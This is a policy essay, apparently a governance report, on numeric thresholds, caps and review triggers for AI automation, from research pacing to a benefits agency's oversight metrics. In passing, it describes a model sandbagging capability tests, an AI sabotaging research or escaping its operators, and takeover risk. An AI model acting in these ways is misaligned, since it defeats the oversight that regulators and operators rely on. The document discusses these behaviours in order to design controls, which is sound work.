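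The sensible use of employment figures is therefore to trigger a review. A state could track hours, pay and new hires by age and occupation from payroll and unemployment insurance records, which are harder to falsify than a stated reason. If young people's employment in exposed occupations fell far enough behind for several quarters, the legislature would have to decide on wage support and training. It would not first have to prove how much of the fall AI had caused. In May 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered a dashboard of AI's effects on employment, built on unemployment insurance data. To serve as a trigger, it would also need figures on new hires, because people who have never had a job rarely appear in unemployment claims.

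## Comparing the limits proposed for AI research

A legislature can wait for several quarters of bad employment figures and still help the people affected, but several quarters may be too long to wait in AI research.

Laboratories adopt AI in their own work much as the insurance office did. Engineers let it write code, then run experiments, then suggest which experiments to run. By August 2026, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development. If AI comes to do all of this work, even without anyone deciding to hand it over, each model could build a better successor faster than people can check it.

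Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that pacing AI as it becomes more capable is "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), but a laboratory that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that each company work out how fast it can safely advance and promise to go no faster, unless it would fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. This exception would free every company from its promise if each could make that case about some rival.

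In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The statement did not specify a quantity to limit. A week later, in August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed several, with numbers. This makes AI research a good case for comparing different limits on the same activity. The group, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, calls its proposals tentative. The simplest is a temporary pause during which companies may use their computers only to serve customers. The group sees this as a stopgap until regulators can enforce something more precise.

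### Shares of computing power

Companies need large numbers of chips to train new models, test ideas for the next ones, and run finished models for customers. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring them to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research. A company with 100,000 chips could then use at most 5,000 to make its models more capable.

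Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check that the chips it reports as serving customers really do so. A company could get around this by having a customer use its model to generate training data and then buying the data back, or by training on its records of what customers did. The group would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data.

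Safety research is harder to check, because much of it also makes models more capable, and the company understands it better than any auditor. Under the proposal, the company would have to publish the results and most of the code, so the auditor would only need to check that it had done so, not judge what each experiment was for. A company that used these chips to improve its products would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. But it might keep its best methods out of the published experiments, which would make them less relevant to its real models. The group would start with a share of about 5 percent, low enough to be acceptable even if all of it went into capabilities, and raise it once the arrangement worked.

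The published research would still help capabilities somewhat. In its modelling, the group assumes it helps as much as another 5 percent of the chips would, so the effective limit is 10 percent.

A limit on a share also loosens as the total grows. Suppose a company used half its chips to improve its models before the rule, and its stock of chips triples every year. Lowering the share to 5 percent cuts the number of chips doing that work by 90 percent, but after about two years the company can use as many chips for it as before and still comply. A limit on the number of chips, which the group mentions as an alternative, would not loosen as the stock grows.

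The shares slow research from the day they take effect. The group estimates that most of the time gained comes while AI is still relatively weak. The group would rather gain that time later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and AI can help more with safety research.

### A capability index

Counting chips also misses better methods, which let a company achieve more with the same hardware. The group therefore wants the government to measure what the models can do, for example with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. If the score rose too quickly, the government could tighten the required shares of computing power. A legislature could also cap the score, forbidding companies to use models above it for AI research.

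Outside testers would need access to a company's unreleased models, and some tests would be private so that the company could not prepare for them. A company might still train its AI to do badly on tests of AI research. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on such tasks, to bring out hidden abilities, and by having AI search the company's research records for evidence of it.

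A limit based on the index takes effect at whatever level of ability the government chooses, so it can start to apply later than a limit set at a fixed share of chips. But the index measures only ability, so a well-controlled model can get the same score as one that tries to escape its operators.

### Only older models

Another proposal would let companies use a model in AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would check the date, but they would also have to examine what newer models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research.

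This rule has more effect when progress is fast. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every nine months, the newest permitted model can handle tasks half as long as the newest model can. If the length doubles every three months, the permitted model can handle tasks only an eighth as long. Someone who doubts that AI will rapidly improve itself should therefore expect the rule to hold research back very little. The rule would also delay the point at which an AI is able to sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

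The group would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but a company could describe ordinary research as safety work. If the exceptions proved too easy to abuse, the group would drop them or limit AI's safety research to the computing power reserved for published work.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that it is hard to say when training ends. If the nine months start after the main training run, a company can keep improving a model that still counts as old. If they start after the last change, a small security fix could make the model unusable for research for another nine months. The reader also worried that more capable models would accumulate without the company learning how they behave in real use. A company could run ten times as many copies of a permitted model, since the rule limits only the model's age.

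### One percent a month

The group prefers to limit risk directly. Several independent assessors would each have an employee's access to a company and estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period leads to an irreversible takeover by AI. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company to stay below a ceiling such as 1 percent a month.

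The figure of 1 percent per company-month comes from an example in which three companies are racing and AI needs 18 months to get from automating all programming to outperforming top experts at virtually everything. In this example, the chance of a takeover at full speed is 75 percent. The group thinks that with the ceiling in place, the United States could reduce that to about 40 percent and stay ahead of China. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. With a 1 percent risk in each, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.99⁵⁴, or 58 percent, which leaves a 42 percent chance of disaster.

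Over a year, three companies at the ceiling would run a combined risk of 1 − 0.99³⁶, or about 30 percent. The total depends on the number of companies, which a ceiling for each company does not limit.

| Companies at the ceiling | Combined risk over a year at 1% a month | Monthly ceiling that would keep the total at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 30% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 45% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 70% | 0.3% |

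*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) puts the current number of frontier laboratories at roughly five. The table's figures hold only if the laboratories' risks are independent. In that case, a regulator who approves each company separately at 1 percent a month allows a combined risk of 45 percent over a year, which nobody has approved. The same mistake closed the Ithaca railway. If one shared flaw would instead bring down all the laboratories in the same month or none, the combined risk over a year would be 11 percent however many there were.

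Even a 1 percent risk a month is extraordinarily high. The group points out that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1 percent monthly risk is about 14,000 times higher per hour, and the accident would be far worse than a plane crash. The group argues in its defence that 40 percent is better than 75, though it says it is highly uncertain about both how fast AI will progress and how hard it will be to keep under control.

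Assessors would review, for example, the company's plans for a model that turns out more capable than expected, or for one caught trying to get unmonitored access to a data centre, and judge whether managers would follow those plans. The company's best means of evasion is to persuade the assessors that its AI is safe. Using several assessors and giving their judgments fixed weights helps, but the group admits that it is difficult to build an institution that can withstand such pressure.

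If three equally weighted assessors estimate the monthly risk at 0.2, 0.4 and 3.3 percent, the average is 1.3 percent and the company must slow down. Replacing the last assessor with one who estimates 0.6 percent lowers the average to 0.4 percent. A month without an incident is consistent with all four estimates, so nobody can find out afterwards who was right. A hostile government could therefore punish a company it dislikes by choosing assessors who give high estimates. A limit on computing power that applies equally to everyone is harder to abuse in this way.

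If the estimates were good, this limit would slow companies most when the danger was greatest. It would also reward them for specific precautions that the other limits don't reward, such as withdrawing a model that misbehaves or choosing a method that is safer but ten times less efficient.

### What a concrete limit loses

The AI Futures Project concedes that computing shares, test scores and the age of models are imperfect proxies for risk, though they are attractive because auditors can verify them. Of the measures it lists, an estimate of the risk itself is closest to what people fear but hardest to check.

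Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) heard the same complaint when they interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Their questions included some about red lines, which are limits that should provoke a major response from developers or governments if crossed. The researchers were divided on red lines. A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of runaway self-improvement. A scientist at a leading laboratory expected verifying compliance to be a nightmare.

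The interviews cannot show how common these views are, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and much has happened since. The forecaster's argument does not depend on how many people share it, and it seems right as far as it goes, but it is not a good reason to prefer the vaguer limit. A former laboratory researcher in the same survey called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", and trustworthiness matters a great deal when companies have billions of dollars at stake.

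The nine-month rule is a partial exception to the pattern. An auditor can check a model's age more easily than its danger, yet the rule takes effect mainly when progress is fast, which is when the group expects the most risk. The rule looks like the best of the simple limits if regulators can agree on when training ends. It does not restrain a reckless company that uses old models, so it would still need a measure of human oversight, such as comprehension audits.

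Laboratories already publish some of the relevant figures, but Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which its published measures of automation would trigger a limit.

### Thresholds set in advance

Several of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed objected to the timing of red lines more than to the idea. A red line may block useful work if a government sets it too early, and is useless if set too late. Five clearly preferred transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research.

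The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, tries to answer the objection with conditional thresholds. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and at what point. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from that research to safety work or wider use of existing AI. The institute wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Department of Commerce, to draft the thresholds with advice from companies and outside testers.

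People who disagree about the future could agree on such a rule today. Someone who thinks runaway progress is impossible should expect that no company will ever reach the threshold. The institute also stresses that progress below the threshold could be much faster than it is now.

The institute's proposal is a sensible way to prepare for a limit, but its weakness is that it gives no numbers. The institute says the guidelines need not bind anyone, and that crossing a threshold would trigger "consideration" of moving resources. This makes the proposal a review trigger, with the usual danger that the responsible body meets and does nothing. The hardest part is left for later, since CAISI would still have to set the thresholds and face the same choice between measuring chips, test scores, model age and estimated risk.

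### What slowing down would cost

The institute is more cautious than the AI Futures Project partly because it gives more weight to the benefits a slowdown could delay, including economic growth and cures for diseases. Moving chips from research to customers would offset some of this loss, since more people could use the AI that already exists.

The other main objection is that Chinese companies may catch up if only American companies slow down. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. On that estimate, the United States could gain about a year by acting alone. A slowdown under an international agreement could last longer, but each country would need to verify what the other's data centres were doing. The institute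 says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on verification technology.

### Whether the government has the power

The AI Futures Project believes the US government could require companies to slow down now, with little preparation. One of its readers replied that no statute mentions shares of computing power or caps on capability, so a president would have to stretch either emergency economic powers, which the Supreme Court has refused to read as permitting peacetime tariffs, or the Defense Production Act, which exists to make factories produce more. The reader estimated that passing a new law and writing rules under it would take four to six years.

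That estimate is probably too long for an emergency. Another reader pointed out that Congress has passed crisis laws within days, and that the administration already stops companies from releasing models it considers a security risk, without a specific law. But a company can challenge an improvised order in court, and a single judge may suspend it.

Auditors also need legal backing. METR's employee-level access at Anthropic has been voluntary, and a third reader warned that a company could withdraw such access just when an audit might restrict its training. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right to enter. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. However, an auditor hired by a company may still see only what the company shows her.

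### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on frontier AI pending in Congress. All would set up a regulator in the Department of Commerce and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in what else the government could limit.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What the government could limit |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | The growth of capabilities, the inputs to development, and how little human oversight a company may use |
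| MONITOR Act | Schiff | The release of advanced models, which would need approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards |

Only the SAFE AI Act directly addresses the pace of research. It would let CAISI require companies to adhere to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" and maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A rule that applies only to releases does little to constrain a model that a laboratory keeps for its own researchers.

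The draft's wording covers most of the quantities that the AI Futures Project proposes. A bound on capabilities could use an index, and a bound on inputs could use shares of computing power. The draft leaves that choice to CAISI, which would still have to pick the number after the draft passed. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, adds that violations would carry civil penalties and that states could set stricter rules.

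The bill has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. The Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. Even if Congress passed the bill on January 1, 2027, CAISI probably could not limit the pace of research before July 2028. In August, the members of the AI Futures Project gave median dates between 2027 and 2030 for when AI companies would rather dismiss all their human programmers than stop using AI.

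## Setting the level and the consequence

If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, CAISI would have to set numerical thresholds, as the insurer's board did when it chose its cap. Whoever sets a threshold also decides what happens when a firm crosses it. The two choices depend on each other, because a rough threshold may be accurate enough to justify a meeting but not to justify stopping work.

### What a measure can support

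Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), thresholds that trigger duties in this way are now common in advanced economies.

Training compute is fairly easy to count, and a developer can estimate it in advance. But it predicts risk poorly because it leaves out how people distribute and use the finished model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) therefore concludes that compute thresholds may work best as an easy way to find developers who deserve closer scrutiny. Figures on actual use may reflect risk well but are hard to collect, as *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) notes.

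A weak proxy is acceptable when it triggers only a minor requirement. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that requiring developers to register a model has almost no downside, so a crude threshold will do, whereas a rule that stops them from deploying it needs careful cost-benefit analysis. The table applies the same reasoning to quantities one might limit.

| | Fits the harm well | Fits the harm poorly |
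|---|---|---|
| Precise | Cap or floor (AI may never change the bank's scoring rules) | Filter for closer scrutiny (training compute) |
| Noisy | Review trigger (AI's part in high-stakes decisions) | Publication only (employers' stated reasons for layoffs) |

A cap takes effect automatically, so it needs a figure that is both precise and closely related to the harm. If the figure lacks either quality, the cap still stops work, whereas a review gives someone a chance to notice the problem.

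### A quantity or a price

Instead of capping an activity, a government can charge for it. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when each is better. If a regulator knew everything, the choice wouldn't matter, because she could find a price that produced any quantity she wanted. But she doesn't know exactly what it costs firms to hold back, so she can't be sure how much a cap will cost them or how much of the activity they will choose at a given price.

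Weitzman's formula for the advantage of the price, in money, is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / 2C″²

C″ is how fast the cost of one more unit of restraint rises. B″ is how fast the benefit of one more unit changes, and it is negative because each further unit usually does less good than the last. σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of one more unit. The price is better when Δ is positive, which happens when the cost curve is steeper than the benefit curve.

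Suppose a regulator wants an insurer to have people settle some claims instead of AI. Each further claim that people settle per week costs the insurer $2 more than the last, and the regulator's estimate of a further claim's cost is typically off by $10. If she charges a fee for each claim that AI settles, her error leads the insurer to assign people about five claims a week more or fewer than she intended. If the benefit of a further claim falls by only $0.50 each time, this difference hardly matters, and the fee beats a quota by $18.75 a week on average. If the benefit falls by $8 each time, the difference is expensive, and the quota beats the fee by $75 a week on average.

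The benefit curve is steep wherever missing the target slightly has large consequences. Weitzman's example is the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. Loss of skill may be an example for AI. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models people who learn by practising, forget what they delegate, and need some skill in order to learn more. It rates AI's ability from 0 to 1, where 1 matches a human expert. In the simulations, people keep more than 80 percent of full skill as long as AI's ability stays below 0.80. They keep 59 percent at 0.85 and only 16 percent at 0.90. After such a collapse, taking the AI away barely helps, because people have too little skill left to learn more.

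If skill behaves like this, a fee for delegating would be dangerous, because a regulator who set it slightly too low could cause nearly all the skill to be lost. A minimum share of work done without AI is safer. In the simulations, making people do 20 percent of tasks without AI preserved 92 percent more skill than the baseline. The exact figures are unreliable, because the researchers fitted the speed of forgetting in each of four fields to a single observed decline. One of those declines was the Polish colonoscopy result, which the Norwegian trial did not reproduce. But the case for a minimum still holds if skill drops steeply at some point, even if the exact point is unknown.

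Lost income is closer to the opposite case. The thousandth lost job does roughly as much harm as the first, so the benefit of preventing each further loss stays fairly constant, while the cost of keeping a person on a task probably rises quickly as a firm moves to tasks that AI does far better. That favours a price. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) proposes a tax on each automated task, on the grounds that displaced workers are also customers. If automating a task removes $100 of spending and ten equal firms share the market, the firm that automates loses $10 of sales and its rivals lose $90 in total, so the tax would be $90.

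To collect a tax on automation, the government would have to know how much each firm has automated. Records of AI purchases may help, but the difficulty is similar to the one that makes a cap on displacement unworkable. The slopes therefore favour a price, but nobody can yet charge it accurately. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that utilities already meter the electricity and water that data centres use, although separating out AI's share is much harder. They also think that harms to rights, such as discrimination, may be poor candidates for a tax. The same seems true of collective influence, because a rich company could pay the tax and carry on.

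Weitzman found that a price has an advantage when there are many independent firms, because those that can hold back at the lowest cost then hold back the most. But a price requires someone to measure how much each firm does, while a quota may need only a pass-or-fail test. An inspector can check whether an insurer passed its drill without AI far more easily than she can count its automated tasks. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, showed that the slope rule also holds when several governments act separately. Each can apply it to its own costs and benefits, even if pollution crosses their borders, provided their uncertainties are independent.

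A regulator may know even less than Weitzman assumed. Kang (2026), in a paper also called *Prices vs. Quantities*, considers a regulator who knows the average harm per use but not which users cause it, and who wants to do as well as possible in the worst case. The best policy for this regulator is a ceiling, because the firms keenest to delegate may be the ones that cause the most harm by delegating, and they would pay a tax and continue. If the regulator learns whether the keenest users tend to do more or less harm than others, a uniform tax can become the best policy.

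### Alarms that go off by chance

Suppose AI settles 27 percent of the insurer's claims, and the board replaces its 40 percent cap with a rule that it must meet whenever the auditor's estimate of AI's share exceeds 30 percent. With a sample of about 490 files, the standard error, or typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is 2 points. The trigger is 1.5 standard errors above the true share, so the estimate will exceed it by chance in 6.7 percent of quarters. Over two years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.933⁸, or about 42 percent.

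Noise also hides real crossings. If the true share were 31 percent, the estimate would come out below 30 in about three of every ten quarters. The board can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence, but it would then react later to real crossings.

| What sets off the review | False alarms per reading at a true share of 27% | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter above 30% | 6.7% | None |
| Two quarters in a row above 30% | 0.4% | At least one quarter |
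| Four-quarter average above 30% | 0.1% | If the share rises 2 points a quarter, it is already 33% when the average reaches 30% |

The single reading may be the best choice for a review, since an unnecessary meeting does little harm. Its false alarm rate of 42 percent over two years is far too high for a cap, because each false alarm takes claims away from the AI for no reason.

A restriction that ends when the share falls should end at a lower level than the one that starts it. If the true share stays at 30 percent and the restriction starts and ends at 30, each reading is equally likely to fall above or below that level, and the restriction would start or stop every other quarter on average. If it starts above 32 percent and ends below 28, it would change only about once in six quarters. A gap also stops the board from lifting a restriction just because the restriction has worked.

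The board could also react to the speed of change. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux considers the trajectory most important, and a share that jumps from 5 to 15 percent in a year deserves attention long before it reaches 30. But a change combines the errors of two readings, so its standard error here is 2.8 points. A trigger set at a 3-point rise in a quarter would go off 14 percent of the time when nothing had changed. Requiring a 6-point rise over a year cuts that to 1.7 percent. However, that trigger would detect a steady rise of 3 points a year only when errors in the readings exaggerated it, so the board also needs a limit on the level.

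### What people do near a line

When a French firm reaches 50 employees, many labour laws start to apply to it, including requirements to set up a works council and a health and safety committee. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2012) found a bulge of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50, a pattern absent in the United States. In a later revision, they estimated that these duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labour, and cost the economy 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely.

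Those firms may have had more employees than they declared. The bulge at 49 appears in the staff numbers on employers' tax returns, but it disappeared when Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, counted employees from social security records instead. Many employers had evidently kept hiring and declared a lower number, which in practice carried no serious penalty. The economic cost may therefore be much smaller than first estimated, and evasion much more common.

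Averaging did not prevent this, even though for most of the period studied the main duties applied only after a firm had reached 50 employees in at least 12 months out of three years. Better records would have helped more. Likewise, an auditor who wants the AI share should take it from the system that pays the claims, which the firm needs anyway, rather than from a form that the manager fills in for the audit.

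Companies sometimes report the number truthfully but change the product to stay under the limit. American export rules restricted chips for China that exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800, which exchanges data at 400 but is otherwise virtually the same as its A100, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. It later designed the H20 specifically to comply with the rules, according to the Institute for Progress. People have most reason to stay just under a threshold when crossing it changes a lot at once. A rule that adds one checker for every 75 claims gives a manager little reason to stop at any particular number.

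Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, the European Commission can place an online service under its strictest supervision once the service reaches 45 million monthly users in the Union. On August 31, 2026, it designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox (Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026)). The decisions rest on user counts that the companies declared themselves (PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026)). Creatives Unite's *Commission* puts Roblox at 46.6 million users, so a count 4 percent lower would have kept it below the threshold.

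ChatGPT's search feature was far above the threshold, but the process was still slow. OpenAI had disclosed 120.4 million users of the feature by October 2025, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), and officials then had to decide whether a chatbot counts as a search engine. OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply, more than a year after the disclosure. The feature's average use in the six months to March 2026 was already about a third higher than the October figure.

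### Four ways to choose the number

The simplest way to set the level is to start from how much reviewers can check. For example, four checkers working 25 hours each can fully review 300 claims a week. This method works well for oversight, but it can't show how much delegation a society should accept.

A board can also set the limit by deciding how much harm it will tolerate. At the three invented insurers, the error rate is 1 percent for careful assessors and 4 percent for AI. If AI settles a share *s* of 1,000 claims and careful assessors settle the rest, 10 + 30*s* errors go unnoticed. A board that will accept 19 errors would therefore limit AI's share to 30 percent. If AI's error rate is really 5 percent, the same tolerance gives a limit of 22.5 percent, so the board needs an accurate estimate of the error rate. The AI Futures Project used this method for its ceiling of a 1 percent takeover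 risk per month.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to do this formally. An authority would first publish the acceptable probability of failure, and testers would then check whether a system meets it. This keeps engineers from deciding a question of values as if it were a technical one. But low probabilities of failure require many tests to verify. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, testers need about 3,000 random cases without a failure. For aviation's standard of one failure in a billion hours, they would need some 340,000 years of operation without a failure, which is why aviation also controls how engineers develop the software.

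For harms that people can't undo, the level should depend on the last point at which they could still turn back. Suppose the insurer believes it could not rebuild its staff once AI settles more than 70 percent of claims. AI's share is growing by 8 points a year, so it would rise by 16 points in the two years the firm would need to decide, hire and train. Subtracting those 16 points and another 4 for sampling error puts the trigger at 50 percent, a level the firm would reach well before the problem felt urgent.

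The 70 percent figure is the weak part of this calculation. MIT's model of shared knowledge also has a tipping point, but the insurer can't use either model to find the tipping point for its own office. In the simulations by Park and colleagues, the critical level of AI ability ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 depending on their assumptions. GPT-4 had reached 0.86 on their index in March 2023, so a cap on AI's ability at that point would have come too late. The insurer would learn more by testing every year how much work its staff can still take back from AI.

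Some levels are political choices. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that thresholds for human participation reflect what legitimacy requires in each field, as well as reversibility. If a five-member committee decides by majority and every winning majority must include at least one person, AI can hold at most two seats. Requiring at least two people reduces that to one seat, and requiring three reduces it to none. Error rates could help choose between these rules for approving road repairs, but they can't determine how many people must agree before the state imprisons someone.

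### When the legislature approves each use

For the most sensitive government uses, a legislature could set the level at zero and allow exceptions. Cullen O'Keefe's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (2026), from the Institute for Law and AI, proposes this for the US executive branch. Congress would list "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home. Using an AI system for any of these would be illegal unless Congress had approved that system.

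The president would submit a description of the system, its test results, its safeguards and who may operate it. Congress could amend the proposal and then approve it by ordinary law, perhaps for a limited time or on a small scale at first. Congress would exempt testing in advance, and probably narrow AI systems too. Officials who knowingly broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties.

O'Keefe's reason is that soldiers and civil servants can refuse an improper order, while an AI built to obey would not refuse one. The Senate confirms department heads but not every clerk, which makes sense when each clerk can do only limited damage. If a few AI systems did most of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as who runs the department.

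Under the proposal, the ban also stays in place if Congress does nothing, whereas after an ordinary review trigger, the AI continues if the board does nothing. One objection is that a gridlocked Congress would block useful systems along with dangerous ones. O'Keefe accepts that this is a reasonable concern and suggests giving Congress its own AI research office, but does not expect that to end the gridlock. That risk seems worth accepting for a few uses where abuse would be hard to undo, but not for thousands of office tools. A company can apply the same principle with a rule that once AI's share passes the trigger, it may not grow further until the board votes to allow it.

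### Whether any number can be justified

Bodkin and colleagues offer their comprehension audits as a more definite test than measures of automation, which lack a threshold for what counts as excessive. But auditors still have to decide how much understanding is enough, and how many failures should cause a unit to lose its authority to release anything. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model affects human decision-making, and these audits may eventually provide better evidence.

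Existing data can't show exactly which level is right, but this matters less if crossing the level triggers a review than if it triggers a cap. If a needless review costs the insurer $20,000 and a missed crossing costs $500,000, the board should accept up to 25 needless reviews for each real crossing it catches. If a needless cap costs $400,000, the board should accept at most one. The European Union's threshold of 45 million users is also a round number, about a tenth of its population, yet the EU has used it to bring ChatGPT under supervision.

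An arbitrary number does need regular revision. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the dilemma for compute thresholds: one set above today's leading models covers only future models, whose abilities are hard to predict, while one set below them may burden developers unnecessarily. The computing power used to train leading models has also doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). At that rate, raising the European threshold tenfold, as some researchers recommend, would make up for only about 20 months of growth. The AI Act allows updates to the threshold but contains no formula for them.

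A board that revises its trigger may go back to deciding one small step at a time. It might raise the trigger from 30 percent to 35, and later to 40, because each time nothing had gone wrong. To avoid this, the rule can require every proposal for a higher level to compare the office with how it was in the first year, including how many claims its staff could settle without AI at that time.

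## A worked case: a benefits agency chooses its numbers

A hypothetical public agency makes 400,000 rulings a year on claims for food and housing benefits. Its managers set aside 30,000 staff hours a year to review the rulings that AI makes. In year one, AI makes 100,000 rulings, so reviewers have 18 minutes for each. In year three, it makes 240,000, so they have 7.5 minutes for each.

Under the agency's guidance, a proper review takes 15 minutes. By the workload formula, 30,000 hours of review cover 120,000 rulings, or 30 percent of the total. AI's share of rulings passes 30 percent in the second quarter of year two, when it makes 37,000 rulings and the reviewers have time for 30,000. Nobody decided that it should, but one team after another handed over a type of claim because the AI had done well on the previous one.

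Real agencies are under similar pressure. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that American states are adopting AI to reduce caseloads, and that advocates see little evidence of safeguards. Michigan has begun using AI so it can review more food-benefit cases, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, Will (2026) quotes an IT manager at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) as saying of human oversight, "we just don't have the resources anymore".

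### Three targets met

Suppose the legislature told the agency to keep AI's share of rulings below 40 percent, stop depending on one supplier, and lay nobody off.

| | Year one | Year two | Year three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulings AI makes | 100,000 | 160,000 | 240,000 |
| AI's true share | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Review time available for each | 18 minutes | 11 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| AI's share as the agency reports it | 25% | 10% | 5% |
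| Concentration index, by supplier | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Staff | 600 | 540 | 480 |
| Recorded layoffs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Planted errors that reviewers catch | 80% | 65% | 35% |

The agency reports success on all three numbers. From year two, clerks press "approve" on most of the AI's rulings, and the agency counts those as human rulings. By year three, only 20,000 rulings, or 5 percent, go out without a click. The agency also gives half the work to a second supplier, which halves its concentration index. But both suppliers use the same model, so a flaw in that model can still affect all 240,000 AI rulings. The agency records no layoffs, because 120 people have left and managers haven't filled their posts.

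Meanwhile the share of planted errors that reviewers catch has fallen from 80 percent to 35 percent. A fall that large is plausible. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from AI. They rated about 80 percent correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20 percent right and the most experienced 46 percent. The agency's reviewers have too little time as well as bad advice.

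If the AI gets 3 percent of claims wrong, it makes 3,000 wrong rulings in year one, and 600 of them get past the reviewers. In year three it makes 7,200, and 4,680 get past.

The agency's director might answer, perhaps correctly, that caseworkers make mistakes too and that the AI has improved. If caseworkers get 2 percent of claims wrong and the AI's error rate has also dropped to 2 percent by year three, the total number of wrong rulings that reach claimants falls from 6,600 to 6,320. But the total would be 4,160 if reviewers still caught 80 percent of the AI's errors. The AI's improvement hides a failure of review that leaves about 2,000 more people a year with a wrong ruling.

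### Which measure would have raised the alarm

The next table gives an alarm level for each measure and shows when the agency would have crossed it. Two of the staff-time figures are based on real estimates. The Food and Nutrition Service, the part of USDA that runs the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), allows 1.5 hours for reading the case record of a denied or closed claim. The Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) puts a full re-check of a household receiving SNAP at about 8.4 staff hours, including 3.5 for field investigation. The table assumes that each planted error takes 1.5 hours to prepare and 15 minutes to review. The smaller figures are guesses.

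| Measure | Alarm level | When the alarm goes off | Staff hours a year to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share as reported | Above 40% | Never | 10 |
| AI's share in 400 audited files | Above 40% | Around the third quarter of year two | 600 |
| Review time per AI ruling | Below 15 minutes | Second quarter of year two | 40 |
| Concentration index, by supplier | Above 5,000 | From the start, until the second supplier arrives | 10 |
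| Concentration index, by model | Above 5,000 | From the start, without a break | 20 |
| Recorded layoffs | Any | Never | 0 |
| Caseworkers on the payroll | 10% below year one | End of year two | 10 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 400 a year | Below 70% in a quarter | Third quarter of year two | 700 |
| Wrong rulings found by fully re-checking 400 of the AI's | Six or more in a year | Probably year three | 3,360 |

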